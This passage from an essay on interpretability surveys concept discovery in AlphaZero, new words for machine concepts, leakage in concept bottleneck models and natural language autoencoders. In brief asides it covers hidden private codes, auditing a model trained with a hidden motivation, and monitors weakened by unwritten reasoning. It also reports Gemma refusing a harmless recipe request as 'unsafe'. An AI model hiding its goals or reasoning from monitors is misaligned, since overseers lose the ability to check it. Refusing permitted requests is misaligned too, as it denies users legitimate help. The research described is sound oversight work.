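Here *z* is AlphaZero's representation of a position. The method also keeps the weights in *v* small, which leaves most of them at zero, so the concept depends on few parts of the representation. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the *PNAS* version, describes meaningful concepts as hard to find because there are so many possible representations.

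The researchers then filtered the concepts for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took another version of the network that did not yet know the concept and trained it on positions that illustrate it. They kept the concept only if this network then chose better moves in new positions where the concept applied. To test novelty, they collected AlphaZero's representations of positions from its own games and from human games, and checked which set could better reconstruct the concept's direction. If the set from AlphaZero's games did better, they took this as a sign that the concept was missing from human play.

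Four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles, then solved puzzles chosen to illustrate the concepts, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. The concepts had no names, so the grandmasters learned from examples alone.

This is the best evidence that people can learn something from a machine's representation that its designers never put there, but the study was small. Every grandmaster saw AlphaZero's continuations, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage. The grandmasters' choosing AlphaZero's move more often also does not show that they could explain why the move was good.

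The method also discards some knowledge, because its first filter removes any concept that another network can't learn from examples, no matter how much the concept helps AlphaZero win. The novelty filter compares concepts with recorded games, so it may pass ideas that grandmasters already know but that rarely appear in those games. The people who took the lessons already knew nearly everything humans know about chess, while a patient trying to understand a diagnosis would start with much less knowledge of medicine.

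### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for what machines have learned. They assume that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, even where the concepts seem to match. Their example of an unnamed machine concept comes from the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, a top professional. The program may have recognised a general pattern that called for the move, but nobody has yet worked out what the pattern is.

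Using an existing word for a machine concept can lead people to assume that they understand it. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment-M", to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet discovered. Marconato's work on matching concepts implies almost the opposite advice, which is to give a machine concept a human name when it changes along with the human concept. The two positions are compatible if people use existing words for concepts that pass this test and coin new ones for the rest.

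To show how a new word could work, Hewitt and colleagues added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. They put the word into prompts, paired each prompt with a better and a worse response, and adjusted the numbers that represent the word so that the better response became more likely. They changed nothing else in the model, so it behaves as before unless someone uses the word.

In the first two experiments, people taught the model a human concept. One word stood for keeping to a requested length. Gemma never met the length limits when asked in ordinary English, but did so much more often with the new word. Another word stood for variety. The researchers tested it with a game in which the model repeatedly guesses a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random would find the right number within *n* guesses with probability

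1 − (8/9)ⁿ

which is 69% after 10 guesses. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance was only about 20%. Adding the new word made its guesses much more varied.

The third experiment conveyed a concept from machine to human. Gemma answered each request several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word, "good-M", on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for an extremely good-M tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote one in rich, effusive language. It refused to give one that was extremely *not* good-M, claiming that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. The researchers note that Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals.

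The word seems to have captured more about bad answers than good ones. Gemma strongly tends to give answers a 4 out of 5. "Extremely good-M" answers averaged 3.8 and "extremely not good-M" answers 3.2, so the word may have done little to raise an answer above the usual level.

Hewitt and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They reply that systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what such systems do. The second is that a long description in existing words would be enough. They accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but say that using these descriptions would make conversation unworkable, as it would if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

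Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that naming a concept doesn't make people understand it, and add that a useful word has to refer to something just beyond what its users already understand. They also say that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, and propose judging a word by whether people can use it to get what they want. None of their experiments tested whether people learned a concept they had lacked. The closest is "Good-M", whose meaning the researchers worked out by reading the answers.

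### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model takes the opposite approach. One part of the network scores named human concepts, such as "irregular border" and "several colours", and a second part computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Marconato and colleagues write that this is appealing because all the information behind the prediction must pass through the concepts, so the explanation should describe what produced the output. A doctor can also correct a score and see how the diagnosis changes.

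If the bottleneck works as intended, it removes everything that the named concepts don't express. Ten yes-or-no concepts can describe at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) kinds of lesion, and every lesion with the same description gets the same diagnosis. Suppose 70 malignant and 30 benign lesions share a description. The model can't diagnose more than 70 of them correctly, even if an ordinary network could diagnose all 100 correctly using a pattern that has no name.

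Training rewards the model for getting around this limit. The scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, not plain yes-or-no answers, which leaves room for extra information. This is concept leakage. Here is an invented example of how a score for "irregular border" could also record whether the photograph contains a ruler:

| Border | Score without a ruler | Score with a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.10 | 0.20 |
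| Irregular | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, every score is correct, so the concept would pass a test of whether it matches its human labels. But a sufficiently flexible second part can learn that 0.20 and 0.90 indicate a ruler and use this in the diagnosis. If a doctor looks at a photograph with a ruler and corrects the border score from 0.90 to 0.10, the new score also indicates that there is no ruler. The diagnosis may then change because of the ruler rather than the border.

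Marconato and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy on concept labels is not enough, and build on a measure by Suter and colleagues that can detect this problem. The measure holds the border fixed and compares the concept's average score before and after other properties are also forced to change. If half of the photographs contain rulers, lesions with irregular borders score 0.85 on average. Forcing a ruler into every photograph raises that average to 0.90. The score would not change if it depended only on the border, so the difference of 0.05 is evidence of the leak.

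If the leaked information is about a ruler, the explanation hides a flaw in the model. But the scores could also leak a real sign of cancer that doctors can't see. The model would then keep its advantage, while the explanation hid what the doctor most needed to learn. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leakage in this example, but would bring back the limit of 70 correct diagnoses in 100.

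### Translating internal activity into text

Instead of changing the model, researchers can try to describe its representations in ordinary language. Anthropic's most developed tool for this, the natural language autoencoder, uses two additional copies of a language model. One copy receives a representation from the original model and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the representation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible, and report

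1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / variance of the representations)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average representation, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text captures most of the variation but not all of it.

The missing part could matter more than its size suggests. In the earlier example of the four X-rays, the lungs account for 99% of the variation, but the readout bases the diagnosis only on the hospital marker. A description that covered the lungs but not the marker would score 0.99 without including anything that determined the diagnosis.

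The reconstruction goal also doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on summaries of ordinary text, which already gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the writer for drifting too far from normal language.

The descriptions have helped with practical problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test with a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motivation. Most audits failed to find the motivation, but automated auditors succeeded 12% to 15%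 of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

The tool's descriptions can also contain made-up details. One description of the model's state partway through a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch an error like this by checking the text, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, so they look for themes that recur across descriptions and confirm them in other ways. For the rhyme, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, turned the edited text back into a representation and used the difference to change the model's activity. The new ending appeared only about half the time. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic's own results show that most of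 the claims in the descriptions are implausible.

Anthropic has nevertheless made tools of this kind central to its work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that his team had moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models down into components and fully explaining them. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs is a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence, and in May Anthropic said natural language autoencoders needed too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training.

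Other tools that read out concepts are improving too. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved version of a tool that shows which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. They found that it more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

The successes so far involve concepts people already have words for, such as "the user is Russian". They are useful for checking on a model, but they don't show that a translator could explain a chess concept that no grandmaster knows. Hewitt and colleagues would expect the translation to be long and clumsy at best. It could also be misleadingly simple if the nearest familiar phrase allows a fairly good reconstruction.

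### Which route suits which user?

The main differences between the routes are in what they preserve and how much work they leave to people:

| Route | What survives of the machine's knowledge | What the user has to do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-aligned representation | Whatever training doesn't shrink or overwrite | Compare familiar-looking cases | A lookalike case has a different diagnosis |
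| Teaching machine concepts | Everything, but people learn only the teachable part | Study many examples, with expert knowledge | People copy the answers without knowing the reasons |
| New words | Everything | Learn what each word means | People give the word a familiar meaning |
| Concept bottleneck | Only what the concepts express, apart from leaks | Know the concepts and check their scores | A score contains information its name doesn't suggest |
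| Translation into text | Everything, but the text covers only part of it | Read the text and check its claims | Fluent text invents details or omits the deciding one |

A doctor with a few minutes per patient can't study a machine's concepts in depth. Alignment has an advantage for such users because it requires the least effort from them. Teaching people the machine's concepts makes more sense for a profession as a whole, because researchers have to find a new sign of disease only once and every later doctor can learn it. Translating the concepts into text currently suits auditors, who have time to confirm what the text suggests.

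A system would preserve all of the machine's knowledge if it kept the original model for the diagnosis and used a separate, human-aligned model to choose the cases. Liu and colleagues reject this arrangement as persuasion.

### Combining human structure with accuracy

Defenders of alignment can reply that a model can gain human structure without losing what it has learned. People's judgments also contain information that a model may lack, such as that a lizard belongs with a dog rather than a fern. This may be why AligNet models generalised better after alignment in most tests. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between how interpretable a vision model's features were and how well it performed, although six models are too few to rule one out.

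The training goal can also preserve what a model has learned. The gLocal transform made a version of CLIP more human-like while slightly improving its classification from a few examples. Liu's insect model, trained on both labels and human judgments, was about as accurate as the ordinary classifier.

These results are good evidence that alignment need not make a model worse at tasks people have defined. They are much weaker evidence about whether alignment preserves knowledge that people lack, because people can supply the right answers in nearly all of the tests. A model could lose every pattern humans can't see and still recognise pet breeds or tell butterflies from moths.

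Training a model both to match human concepts and to predict labels protects knowledge that people lack only where it helps predict the labels. Suppose a pattern in photographs of skin lesions that no doctor can see predicts both cancer and how well a treatment will work. If the cancer labels come from biopsies, dropping the pattern would cause diagnostic errors, so training tends to preserve it. If the labels are doctors' opinions based on the same photographs, the pattern may not help predict them, and training could discard it. If one pattern predicts cancer and another predicts the response to treatment, biopsy labels protect only the first. The model could then match doctors' sense of similarity and diagnose cancer as well as before, but no longer help them choose a treatment.
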